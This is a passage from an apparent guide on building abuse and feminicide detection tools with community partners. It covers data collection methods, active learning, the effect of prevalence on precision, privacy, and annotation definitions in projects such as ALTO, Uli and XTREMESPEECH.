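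### News alerts for activists who record feminicides

A project with activists in the Americas decided what its tool would do much earlier, but still found that its data served some partners better than others. These activists record feminicides, the gender-related killings of women and girls, because official figures are often missing or disputed. They find cases mostly in the news and copy the details one by one into a spreadsheet. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) describes interviews with ten such groups, followed by design work with two.

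The researchers had considered a system that would find cases, verify them and add them directly to the database. The activists rejected this idea. Catherine D'Ignazio, one of the project's leaders, told MIT News that they saw bearing witness, including its emotional burden, as an important part of the work. The partners settled on email alerts that suggested articles and a browser extension that highlighted names, places and dates. A person still decided whether each killing was a feminicide. Choosing alerts made the data simpler to produce, because an alert system needs only articles marked as relevant or irrelevant.

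The system searched news services every day for each group's keywords. A classifier scored the articles, and the system dropped those below a threshold, normally 0.75. It then grouped articles that seemed to be about the same killing, because activists had said that reading about one death over and over was exhausting. *News as Data for Activists*, by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, reports that the general English and Spanish classifiers each learned from about 400 hand-labelled articles. For the group Women Count USA, about 15,000 articles a day matched the keywords, and the classifier kept fewer than 1% of them.

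On a test set of 74 articles, the model classified 81% correctly and found 93% of the relevant ones. The set was too small to show how the model would perform on thousands of articles a day or across different groups of victims. Differences between victim groups emerged in the spring of 2021, when seven activist groups used the tools for eight weeks. Each week they rated their agreement that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

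| Killings the group recorded | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women killed in incidents involving police officers | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in an area (four groups) | 3.86 |

Each of the three lower ratings comes from a single group over a few weeks, so the exact figures mean little, but the groups' reports are consistent with the ratings. Groups recording all feminicides found several cases a week through the alerts, including some they would otherwise have missed. Those recording the killings of Black or Indigenous women sometimes received no useful articles, or so many irrelevant ones that the alerts took more time than they saved.

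Dogan offers several explanations. The 400 or so articles may have included too few about Black and Indigenous women, and the search terms may have missed others. Journalists also write about these victims differently. Bhargava and colleagues add that articles often leave out a victim's race or Indigenous identity and misgender trans people, so the text gives a classifier few clues to the victim's identity. News outlets also never report some killings.

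The team could address the first of these problems. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes both rounds of annotation aimed at the models' weaknesses and models designed for particular groups of victims. To find women killed by police, for instance, the team combined a model that recognised articles about police violence with another trained only on those articles to pick out the feminicides. In early checks, Bhargava and colleagues found that a much higher fraction of the specialised models' results was relevant.

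Many Black and Indigenous news outlets publish through Facebook or text-message groups, as PDFs, or not online at all, so the system could not collect their reports, and better training could not fix this. The activists already knew that the press neglected these victims. Before anyone labelled an article, asking each group where it had found its last 20 cases might have shown how little of that material the system could reach.

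The pilot's classifiers used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that weighs features of the text. A team starting now would probably try a language model with a written policy before labelling 400 articles. The partnership has continued, and by 2022, 26 groups were using the alerts. According to Ars Electronica, an arts organisation that gave the project an honorary mention, since 2023 the project has worked with five Brazilian organisations and begun preparing a Swahili model with Femicide Count Kenya. Northeastern University's *Counterdata Network* describes similar alerts for groups that monitor mass shootings, anti-trans violence and the criminalisation of pregnancy.

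### When partners may decide against an AI tool

The activists rejected one kind of automation but accepted another. Partners may also decide that no AI tool is worth building, although none of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed gave participants that choice.

One good reason not to build a tool is that the harm leaves too little trace in any data the tool could use. Data & Society, a research institute, makes this argument about systems that assess the risk of domestic violence. These systems learn from institutional records, so they may miss abuse that leaves no visible injury or report, and their scores can make an incomplete picture look objective. If partners say that most of the abuse they deal with happens in private messages or is never recorded, labelling more public posts won't help.

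Partners may also find that a simpler tool is enough. In the feminicide pilot, the highlighter helped groups in Latin America and the United States scan articles and copy out information. It did not have to identify which killings were relevant, which the alerts had failed to do for some groups.

A tool can also create work for the people who use it. Suppose volunteers spend ten hours a week searching the news and find five cases. An alert system finds the same five but also sends 200 irrelevant articles. At two minutes each, reading and rejecting them takes nearly seven hours, so the system saves about three hours a week but makes the volunteers read 200 more articles, many of them about violence. Not every group would accept that trade. Groups would also have to consider who will keep the system running. When one of the news services behind the feminicide alerts had problems in late 2021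 and early 2022, the system delivered nothing for more than three months and use fell.

Deciding against a tool also has downsides. People go on reading the abuse by hand, and some of them burn out. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA used the alerts to find 38 cases in one week, from sources she had never seen before. Rejecting the system for everyone because it failed others would have taken those alerts away from her. It makes more sense to let each partner decide for its own work, ideally after a short trial and before anyone pays for thousands of labels.

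Some of the same researchers have since returned to the more basic question of whether AI should have any role in such work. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) held annotation workshops with journalists and activists on news coverage of gender-related violence, without assuming the answer. Few funding proposals allow for the answer to be no. A proposal could do so by promising either a working tool or a public explanation of why the partners decided against it.

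## Collecting the data

Whichever tool the partners choose, someone has to find examples of the harm, and very few ordinary posts contain any. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had annotators label 45,000 posts from Kenya, all published on Twitter within one 24-hour period in September 2022. They drew 30,000 at random and the other 15,000 with a preference for posts that attracted more likes, replies and shares. Zhang and colleagues count only 17 cases of online gender-based violence among the posts.

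The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the annotators were looking for hate speech and may have passed over other abuse, such as the publication of a woman's address. But at 17 cases in 45,000 posts, a team would have to read about 1.3 million to find 500. One person reading 100 posts an hour, the speed that Tonneau and colleagues assume for moderators, would need more than 13,000 hours.

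Most projects therefore build an enriched sample, in which harmful posts are more common than in ordinary traffic. They have to guess where to find harmful posts, and every method finds some kinds of abuse more easily than others.

### Partners' keywords

The usual method is to ask partners for slurs and phrases, then collect posts that contain them. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured how much searching by keyword helps, using YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. They took terms from earlier research, asked a language model for more, and had three reviewers for each country correct the lists. Of the comments found with these keywords, 66% were about gender, compared with 24% to 35% of comments drawn at random. Only about half of the 1,530 listed terms appeared in the comments.

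Like a word filter, a keyword search misses abuse written in ordinary words. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) counted slurs and swear words in several abuse datasets. Only 22 of 1,430 abusive posts in a dataset collected by keyword contained neither, compared with 2,163 of 2,927 in another dataset. A classifier trained on the keyword dataset would have almost no examples of polite or coded abuse to learn from. It might also learn to treat all swearing as abuse, and flag people who swear for emphasis or use a slur they have reclaimed.

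Partners can suggest words that outsiders would miss. Meedan's *Detecting tech-facilitated gender-based violence in Swahili, Levantine Arabic, and African French* gives the example of "asalimiwe", Swahili for "let them be greeted". During protests against a Kenyan finance bill in 2024, it became a call to publish a politician's phone number or address so that a crowd could harass them. Some people later used it against women. A keyword list written before 2024 would probably not include the word, and a search for it would return posts aimed at politicians as well as posts aimed at women.

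No word list would have caught another Kenyan post that Meedan describes. It showed a woman blowing smoke from her nostrils and compared her to a Mitsubishi truck with a 1960s number plate, implying that she was too old to marry. To include comments that their lists missed, Koch and colleagues added 200 per country that matched none of the terms. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, describes another option, which it calls boosted random sampling. Researchers start with a random sample and then use rules of thumb to raise the share of harmful posts.

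### Community tiplines

A tipline is an account on a messaging app to which people can forward harmful posts. It can collect posts from private chats, which no search can reach. One of Meedan's partners, the Brain Builders Youth Development Initiative (BBYDI), ran a tipline for French-language abuse in Togo. It invited people to send screenshots, links or short descriptions through Facebook Messenger, anonymously if they wished.

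Most of the evidence on who uses tiplines comes from fact-checking. In *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021) studied a WhatsApp tipline during India's 2019 election. The tipline covered the most popular content well, and often received it before it appeared in large public groups. But a woman who is sent a threat may be the only person who has it, and she may not want to share it with strangers. Tiplines will therefore probably catch public pile-ons better than private threats.

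Each tipline also has its own audience. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) analysed 580 tips that 451 people had sent to a group of fact-checking organisations, and none of these people had sent tips to more than one organisation. A women's charity would likewise hear mainly from people who already follow it. About 66% of the tips were out of scope or gave too little information to check, so the charity's staff would also have a lot of sorting to do. Advertising the tipline more widely may not help much, since a larger audience may simply send the same items again (*Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election*, 2024).

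### Replies to known targets

Researchers can instead collect the messages sent to people who are likely to receive abuse. This method needs no keywords, so abuse in ordinary words is as likely to be included as slurs. *Will I Get Hate Speech* (2025) uses a Twitter dataset collected this way, in which 16.3% of 153,144 direct replies were abusive. "Abusive" is a broader label than "hateful", but a team working with such replies would need to read far fewer posts to find examples.

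The choice of targets biases the data. Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright (2024), in *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse*, collected 45.5 million tweets aimed at 4,602 British politicians, footballers and journalists. Nearly three quarters of the tweets were addressed to men, and a small number of people received most of the abuse. A classifier for gendered abuse trained on a random sample of these tweets would learn mostly from insults to a few famous men.

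Choosing only women as targets solves part of the problem. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) selected 38 women in the British parliament, collected tweets connected with particular political events, and ranked them by engagement to decide which to annotate. This method picks out posts that drew attention during public rows and misses routine abuse that few people saw. Neither project covers women who are not public figures, such as those in small communities whom Amina and Scottish Women's Aid described to Dinkar and colleagues.

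The method also depends on the platform's cooperation. Burke-Moore and colleagues had to stop on 14 March 2023, when they lost access to Twitter's data service.

### Items written by community members

People who know the harm can also write the data or supply material for it. To build *WinoQueer*, a benchmark that tests language models for bias against LGBTQ+ people, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them. They read all the answers and extracted 182 phrases, such as "are sinful".

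A program then inserted the phrases into 11 sentence templates, with different names, pronouns and identities. It paired each sentence with a version about straight or cisgender people. The test measures which sentence in each pair a language model rates as more likely. A model without bias would rate the stereotype about LGBTQ+ people as more likely in 50% of pairs, and a higher figure indicates bias.

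The survey identified stereotypes about particular groups, such as bisexual or transgender people, that benchmarks often overlook. But Felkner and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, online community groups and social media, and accepted only English speakers. The resulting benchmark is also less varied than its 45,540 sentence pairs suggest, because there are about 250 pairs for every phrase, and nobody would write some of the sentences. Like the hateful messages that charity staff wrote for CONAN, the sentences have no author, date or audience. That matters less for a benchmark of stereotypes than for training an abuse filter, which has to recognise what people actually post.

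Natural text from the community can be useful too. Felkner and colleagues further trained language models on either tweets or news articles about LGBTQ+ topics, and the tweets, many of which came from the community, reduced bias more. A project at the University of California, Los Angeles, plans to ask community members to write examples that resemble what they encounter. According to *Community Grounded Hate Speech Detection*, the project will work particularly with Black communities, whose posts existing detectors wrongly filter out.

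### ALTO: tips, searches and active learning

ALTO, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, combines tipline submissions with posts found by keyword search. Meedan worked on it with the Jordan Open Source Association, the Kenya ICT Action Network and BBYDI, which is based in Nigeria and covered French-speaking West Africa. The partners ran and promoted tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger. Because some regions sent far more than others, the team also searched X for keywords the partners had chosen. Someone typed each keyword into the search bar and scrolled through the results while a script saved them, so X's ranking influenced which posts the team found.

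The team kept only text and dropped tips from image and video platforms such as Instagram and TikTok. The young people who advised Equally Safe Online would probably have objected, because they had persuaded that project's team to include images and memes.

| | Levantine Arabic | African French | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 8,710 | 5,628 | 4,798 |
| Posts annotated | 954 | 1,026 | 1,042 |
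| Alpha: is the post about gender? | 0.399 | 0.661 | 0.553 |
| Alpha: broad type of harm, if any | 0.538 | 0.534 | 0.474 |
| Alpha: specific type of harm | 0.627 | 0.451 | 0.624 |

Annotators labelled 3,022 of the roughly 19,000 posts. The team chose these over several rounds of active learning, in which a model selects the items whose labels are likely to improve it most. This cost less than labelling every post and exposed the annotators to less abuse.

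1. **Start with variety.** A program grouped similar posts together and selected a spread of 50 in Arabic, 100 in French and 50 in Swahili.
2. **Add uncertain and unusual posts.** A second program compared posts by similarity and selected between 100 and 137 more in each language.
3. **Train a first model.** The team trained a language model on the labelled posts and ran it on the rest. Annotators then labelled 113 to 217 posts that the model was unsure about or that looked unfamiliar to it.
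4. **Retrain and repeat.** Later models predicted several labels at once. They selected most of the dataset: 557 posts in Arabic, 632 in French and 742 in Swahili.

To measure how unsure the model was, the team used normalised entropy:

entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all the labels) / log K

Here p is the probability the model gives to a label, and K is the number of labels. With two labels, a post the model scores 50–50 has an entropy of 1, the maximum. At 95–5, entropy is about 0.29. Annotators get the 50–50 post first because the model learns more from their answer.

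If the first few hundred posts include no abuse disguised as advice, the model may also classify all such posts as harmless with high confidence, so that they are never selected for annotation. The team tried to prevent this by also selecting posts unlike the earlier ones, which it identified from the activations in the model's last layer.

Active learning probably lowers agreement as well, because posts that are hard for a model to classify are often hard for people too. ALTO's alphas may therefore be lower than the same annotators would have reached on an ordinary mix of posts.

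The number of posts in each category is also a poor measure of how common that harm is. ALTO has 87 Swahili posts labelled as doxxing (publishing or threatening to publish someone's private information), but none in Arabic or French. Doxxing may be more common in Kenya, or the Kenyan searches may have been better at finding it.

### What the ALTO models learned

For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept 2,117 posts on which the annotators agreed, differed only slightly or had their disagreement settled by an expert. They dropped the other 30% of posts, which probably included many of the hardest cases, so the models described below would probably have scored lower on the full set.

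The team compared four existing models with new ones that it fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled posts. It divided ALTO into five parts and, for each part, tested a model trained on the other four. The table gives F1 for gender-based violence.

| Model | Arabic | French | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 0.733 | 0.657 | 0.515 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 0.721 | 0.675 | 0.498 |
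| Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer | 0.715 | 0.643 | Not supported |
| Learning from the Worst, an English model used with machine translation | 0.685 | 0.619 | 0.504 |
| Fine-tuned, one model per language | 0.818 | 0.739 | 0.679 |
| Fine-tuned, one model for all three | 0.754 | 0.699 | 0.674 |

The fine-tuned models had an advantage, since the same annotators labelled both their training data and the test data. Still, the gain was largest in Swahili, where existing models missed more than half of the abuse. About a thousand well-chosen posts seem to help a lot in a language that other developers have neglected.

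The gain came with many more false alarms on some harmless posts. Each cell in the next table gives two false-positive rates (the share of harmless posts that the model wrongly flagged), first for posts about gender and then for all other posts.

| Model | Arabic | French | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 12% / 2% | 54% / 3% | 19% / 4% |
| Fine-tuned, one model per language | 23% / 4% | 45% / 6% | 66% / 22% |
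| Fine-tuned, one model for all three | 59% / 10% | 79% / 14% | 75% / 26% |

One false alarm was a French post in which a woman complained that a man had taken her for a "go facile", slang for a promiscuous girl. Hiding her post would silence someone the filter was supposed to protect.

The team's collection method probably explains part of this. ALTO's counts imply that 59% to 73% of its posts about gender were abusive, depending on the language. In the random YouTube sample, Koch and colleagues found that only 18% of comments about gender were negative, among those whose attitude was clear. A model trained on ALTO could learn to treat a post about women as probable abuse. According to *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), the ratio of offensive to normal examples in a dataset also affects whether a classifier makes more false alarms or misses more abuse.

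A tipline won't supply many harmless posts about women because people use it to report abuse. To fill this gap, partners could collect more of these posts separately, including jokes between friends, reclaimed slurs and angry posts by survivors.

### Why scores fall when harm is rarer

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on a collection of older datasets. All the existing models did much worse there, with an average F1 of 0.202 compared with 0.675 on ALTO. Much of the drop came from the lower prevalence of harmful posts, which made up about 7% of the older data and 42.7% of ALTO's test set.

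Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the model:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all posts that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged by mistake. Suppose a tool's recall stays at 0.80 and its false-positive rate stays at 0.15.

| Prevalence | Harmful posts flagged per 1,000 | Harmless posts flagged per 1,000 | Precision | F1 |
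|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.7% | 342 | 86 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 7.4% | 59 | 139 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 8 | 149 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The tool is equally good in every row, but at 1% prevalence, 19 out of 20 of its flags are wrong. Its false-positive rate would have to fall below 1% for even half of them to be right. At the prevalence in the Kenyan sample, only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

In practice, recall and the false-positive rate change too. Given the fine-tuned Arabic model's recall and false-positive rate on ALTO, the formula predicts a precision of 0.51 at the prevalence of the older Arabic data, close to the 0.56 the model reached. For the French model the formula predicts only 0.08, but the model reached 0.36 because its false-positive rate fell from about 28% on ALTO to 3% on the older data. Harmless posts in ALTO were unusually hard to classify, because keyword searches supplied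 many of them and active learning favoured borderline cases. The fine-tuned models had also trained on part of the older data, so their lead there doesn't show how much ALTO alone contributed.

The existing models' average recall fell from 0.682 to 0.485. The prevalence of harmful posts cannot explain this drop, because recall does not depend on the number of harmless posts. The older datasets also cover other dialects and define harm differently. The Swahili test set had only three harmful posts, too few to compare models.

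Random samples show how much worse detectors can perform in real use. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate speech detectors on academic datasets and on random tweets from one day. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Guessing would score far lower on the random tweets, at about 0.7%, which is the average share of hateful tweets in the sample.

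A tool with poor precision can still help choose which tweets people should read. In their later audit, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall, but about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. A charity could check that 3.2% by hand, though hiding them all automatically would be unwise.

An enriched sample makes sense for training, but a project also needs a random sample from the place where people will use the tool. Koch and colleagues collected 1,500 comments of each kind per country. Their best classifier for detecting whether a comment mentioned gender did about as well on the random comments as on the whole dataset. This test was easier than most because about three in ten of the random comments were about gender.

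### Protecting people without losing the context

Posts about abuse often identify the person under attack. Zhang and colleagues replaced usernames and links with placeholders to protect privacy, but the identity of the target can be what makes a post abusive. Meedan describes a Jordanian proverb about a henhouse where only the plucked bird remains, meaning that only the least qualified person is left talking. The proverb is harmless on its own, but in ALTO's source material someone had aimed it at a female human-rights lawyer. An annotator who couldn't see who the target was would have no reason to label it as abuse.

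The surrounding conversation can matter just as much. Some of the randomly sampled tweets in *HateDay* were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the posts they answered. Koch and colleagues showed annotators only the text of each comment, without the video's title or the surrounding comments. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, warns that missing context makes annotators less certain and introduces bias.

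One compromise is to remove the target's name but keep their role. Burke-Moore and colleagues replaced usernames with placeholders specific to each profession, so a reader could still tell whether a tweet was aimed at a footballer or a politician. For the proverb, "a woman who is a human-rights lawyer" might be enough, although in a small country that could identify her too. Partners can judge this better than researchers.

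A project can also show annotators the full conversation on a secure system and publish only the redacted text. This gives better labels, but the published version would show the proverb without its target and with the label "abusive". A model trained on that version might learn to flag the proverb wherever it occurs. A dataset should therefore indicate which labels depended on information that the public version leaves out.

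Zhang and colleagues withheld every post labelled as doxxing to protect survivors. This seems right, but it means other developers can't use those posts to improve their tools. The existing models missed between 62% and 77% of the 13 Swahili doxxing posts in the experiments, so more training data on doxxing would be especially useful.

Removing names does not make a post anonymous, because anyone can paste its text into a search engine and may find who wrote it. For their audit, Tonneau and colleagues published the tweets' identification numbers and labels but not the text. Other researchers have to retrieve the text from the platform, which they can't do if the author has deleted the tweet. This respects people's decision to delete a post, but it shrinks the dataset. After five months, about 20% of the hateful tweets were gone.

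Consent is simplest when people write or describe the material themselves. Felkner and colleagues told survey participants that they would publish short excerpts and keep full answers confidential. A screenshot sent to a tipline may come from a bystander, and the woman in it may not know about the report. BBYDI tells people to leave out personal details they don't want to share, which protects the sender more than the woman. Before a screenshot enters the dataset, the partner organisation could black out her name and face and, if it is safe to contact her, ask for her consent.

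## Writing the label definitions

An annotator who knows that someone aimed a proverb about a plucked bird at a woman lawyer still has to decide whether an insult to her competence is abuse. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies a written definition whether or not they agree with it, while in descriptive annotation, each annotator gives their own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues proposed these terms in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) because most earlier datasets had been built without a deliberate choice between the two approaches.

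### One definition or many opinions

Prescriptive annotation suits a tool that has to behave in one particular way. A platform with a content policy needs labels that follow it, and so does a charity that runs a filter for its clients. Because the definition is written down, outsiders can read it and object to it. Disagreement between annotators is also useful, since it means somebody has misapplied the definition or the definition is unclear.

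Descriptive annotation works more like a survey. It suits research into who finds what abusive, or a filter that adapts to its user. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. But capturing a representative range of opinion can require dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each post. One study they cite surveyed 641 people about only 15 examples.

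Bhandari also recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation, and would use a looser definition with fewer criteria for a descriptive project. But a loose definition does little to help annotators agree. Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups, gave each group different instructions, and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts. The table shows each group's average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance.

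| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

If annotators receive only a two-sentence definition of gendered abuse, their labels will probably reflect their own opinions, even though the project team believes they applied a rule.

The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply detailed guidelines consistently, but they could apply bad guidelines just as consistently. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing a single definition may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. This is a good reason to involve partners early, because once labelling starts, annotators are supposed to follow a prescriptive definition even if they think it is wrong.

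### Drafting a definition with partners

One way to write a prescriptive scheme with partners is to alternate between drafting and trial labelling:

1. Partners bring posts they have dealt with, including some they argued about.
2. Researchers and partners draft a rule for each label, with its exceptions and examples on both sides of the line.
3. Several people label the same small batch without consulting each other.
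4. They go through the disagreements together, and partners decide what to change.
5. They repeat the exercise with new posts, because the old ones would partly test their memory of the discussion.
6. When they settle on a final version, they relabel any earlier posts that the changes affect.

The fourth step takes the most judgement, because disagreements have different causes. If someone misread the rule, clearer wording or more practice may be enough. If the rule doesn't cover the case, partners need to extend it. Someone may also understand the rule but reject it. The partners then have to choose, and it is worth recording the view they turned down so that later users know the definition was disputed.

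Sometimes one annotator knows something that another doesn't. *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation*, a discussion paper published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes an example from AI4Dignity, a project with fact-checkers in four countries. One Indian fact-checker read the Hindi phrase "ke naam par" ("in the name of") as nationalist rhetoric without much malice. A colleague explained that people also use it to mock members of the scheduled castes, who are eligible for reserved jobs and university places, as always ready to take whatever is free. A majority vote between annotators who had never spoken could easily have produced the wrong label.

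### How Uli arrived at its questions

Uli's annotators started work in March 2022, eight months after the team began its interviews. Arora and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with more than thirty activists and researchers who worked on gender and minority rights in South Asia. Participants said that whether a statement was abusive depended on who made it, whom it was aimed at and what was happening at the time.

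Participants found over-filtering acceptable for some kinds of post, such as hate speech. Uli runs in the user's own browser, so a wrongly hidden post disappears only for the person who chose to install the tool, although she may miss something she needed to see. Participants also wanted Uli to catch abuse that platforms leave up because it breaks no rule. The team therefore adopted a broad definition.

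To find posts for annotation, the team collected about 1.3 million tweets from 2018 to 2021. Each tweet contained a slur that activists had supplied, came from a known abuser or replied to an influential woman. Most were not abusive, and the budget covered only about 8,000 posts per language. The team scored the tweets with existing models for offensive language, misogyny and hate speech, then averaged the scores. For English and Hindi, it divided the scores into ten bands and drew 1,000 posts from each of the four middle bands, 800 from each of the next four and 400 from each of the two end bands. For Tamil, where some bands held too few posts, it drew 4,000 from each half of the scale.

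This gave annotators many posts for which the models' scores were uncertain or conflicting. But the models had learned from other projects' definitions of abuse, so a kind of abuse they all scored near zero would have had little chance of being selected, even though the tool was meant to catch what other systems miss.

Four researchers on the team, all of marginalised genders, then tested labels on small batches of posts. They began with detailed categories for the theme (such as transphobia or body shaming), the kind of abuse (such as sarcasm or threats) and whether it was explicit. Over three months they reduced these to two questions: whether a post was gendered abuse, and whether its language was explicit or aggressive. They wanted a short form because the outside annotators would be activists and researchers with other commitments.

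The team invited those annotators in once agreement among its own members exceeded 0.3. This was a low threshold, well below the agreement achieved with Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines, although the posts and questions were different. Reaching it showed that the team members understood the questions in roughly the same way. Waiting for 0.7 might have taken many more months, or pushed the team towards a narrower definition that was easier to apply but further from what the activists had described.

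The new annotators worked in pairs. Each pair labelled a hundred posts, discussed their disagreements and repeated the exercise two or three times. Some disagreements came from misreading the guideline, but others arose because annotators had imagined different recipients. The team had replaced every username with a placeholder, so nobody could see whom a tweet addressed. One annotator might label "go back to where you came from" as gendered abuse because she imagined it was sent to a woman activist, while her partner, who imagined a male politician, might not.

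The team responded by splitting the question about gendered abuse in two:

- **Narrow question:** is the post gendered abuse when *not* directed at a person of marginalised gender or sexuality?
- **Broad question:** is it gendered abuse when it *is* directed at such a person?

A post declaring that women are unfit for public life should get a yes to both questions, while an attack on a woman journalist's religion should get a yes only to the broad one.

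The split was a simple way to deal with missing context. Annotators no longer had to guess the recipient's gender, and the team did not have to reveal anyone's identity. On 6,058 posts, about a quarter of the total, at least one annotator answered the two questions differently. In Hindi, the share was 40%. However, using a tool trained on the broad question means assuming that the recipient belongs to a marginalised gender or sexuality. That is reasonable for most of Uli's intended users, but not for a filter that everyone on a platform shares.

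### Which question is label 1?

Published accounts of the Uli data conflict over which question is which, so anyone who downloads the data has to work it out. Some of the conflict comes from a shared task, a competition in which teams build systems with the same data. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition, and *Breaking the Silence* (Vetagiri, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning entry.

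| Account | Label 1 | Label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, wording of the questions | Narrow | Broad |
| Arora and colleagues, explanations under the final questions | Broad | Narrow |
| Vaidya and colleagues | Broad | Narrow |
| Vetagiri and colleagues | Narrow | Broad |

Judging by the annotators' answers, label 2 is almost certainly the broad question. A post that is gendered abuse whoever receives it should also be gendered abuse when a woman receives it, so answering yes to the narrow question alone makes little sense. The English and Hindi annotators answered yes to label 2 alone 4,521 times and to label 1 alone only 673 times. The explanations in Arora and colleagues' paper therefore appear to be swapped, and Vaidya and colleagues' overview seems to number the labels the wrong way round.

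One Hindi annotator gave 412 of those 673 odd answers. These answers would make sense if the annotator followed the swapped explanations, under which label 1 covers posts that become gendered abuse only because of their target, but the annotator may have read the labels another way. A project can check for impossible combinations after the first hundred posts and ask the annotator about them.

### Agreement and model scores in Uli

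The table uses the narrow and broad names to avoid the numbering problem. The F1 scores are macro-averaged and are for XLM-T, the better of the two models that Arora and colleagues trained.

| | English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 7,638 | 7,714 | 7,914 |
| Share with only one annotator | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| Alpha: narrow question | 0.402 | 0.396 | 0.488 |
| Alpha: broad question | 0.258 | 0.314 | 0.411 |
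| Alpha: explicit or aggressive language | 0.350 | 0.501 | 0.721 |
| F1: narrow question | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| F1: broad question | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| F1: explicit or aggressive language | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

XLM-T had already been trained on tweets, which probably helped. The other model, IndicBERT, scored below 0.5 in four of the nine cases, which is about as bad as giving every post the same answer.

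The broad question had the lowest agreement in every language. Telling annotators to assume that the recipient was of a marginalised gender removed one source of disagreement, but they still differed on which hostile posts counted as gendered abuse. Agreement in English was 0.258, below the threshold the team had set for itself before involving others.

Low agreement matters more because about four in five posts had a single annotator. The team chose to have three people label only a fifth of the posts so that it could cover more posts within its budget. For most of the dataset, the label is therefore one activist's reading, and a colleague might well have labelled the post differently.

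Uli falls between the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. Its annotators had a written guideline, but the team expected them to disagree and published their separate answers. Röttger and colleagues consider this middle ground undesirable because the data neither reflects one view consistently nor captures many views properly. The criticism is partly fair here, since agreement on gendered abuse is too low for a strict policy and most posts have too few annotators for a survey. The labels still seem useful for training a personal filter whose users would rather hide too much than too little, and the separate answers let others see where the definition was unclear.

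The shared task also shows that official test scores can fall when a project adds labels made under other definitions. Vetagiri and colleagues' models for label 1 had F1 scores of 0.79 in English, 0.70 in Hindi and 0.74 in Tamil on posts held back from the team's training data. Their overall score on the official test set, where every post had three annotations, was 0.616. For another part of the competition, they added large outside datasets on hate speech and abusive comments. Scores on the held-back posts rose to between 0.78 and 0.84, but the official score fell to 0.572.

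The test set now included many posts from the added datasets, so the models were partly graded on other people's definitions. A mistake in merging could also have lowered the official score, because one of those datasets labels posts 0 for abusive and 1 for harmless, the reverse of Uli.

### XTREMESPEECH and its three degrees of severity

Uli's team reduced its detailed categories to a few yes-or-no questions. AI4Dignity, a collaboration between anthropologists, computational linguists and fact-checkers, tried to preserve degrees of severity. Its dataset, XTREMESPEECH, contains 20,297 passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Thirteen independent fact-checkers found the passages on social media and in messaging groups and labelled them (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022, *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*). Some were themselves immigrants, LGBTQI+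 people or members of targeted ethnic or caste groups.

| Category | What it covers | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Uncivil speech about a group, or about politicians, the media or the state | Moderation, but generally not removal |
| Exclusionary | Speech that calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group | Removal in most cases |
| Dangerous | Speech with a reasonable chance of triggering harm to a vulnerable group | Urgent removal |

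Researchers based the definitions on earlier academic work and then discussed them with the fact-checkers. AI4Dignity also held a half-day meeting with fact-checkers and civil-society partners to develop the annotation form. These discussions changed the list of target groups considerably, but the three degrees of severity remained in place.

The "dangerous" category was the hardest to apply. A passage had to meet five conditions: it called for harm, its author had great influence over the audience, the audience had fears or grievances to exploit, the target group was historically disadvantaged, and the author had an effective way to spread the message. But the researchers had not asked for information about the authors, and had forbidden fact-checkers to record anything that identified an author. One German fact-checker asked how the team could call speech dangerous when it was unsure about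 the sender, let alone the sender's influence.

| | Brazil | Germany | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
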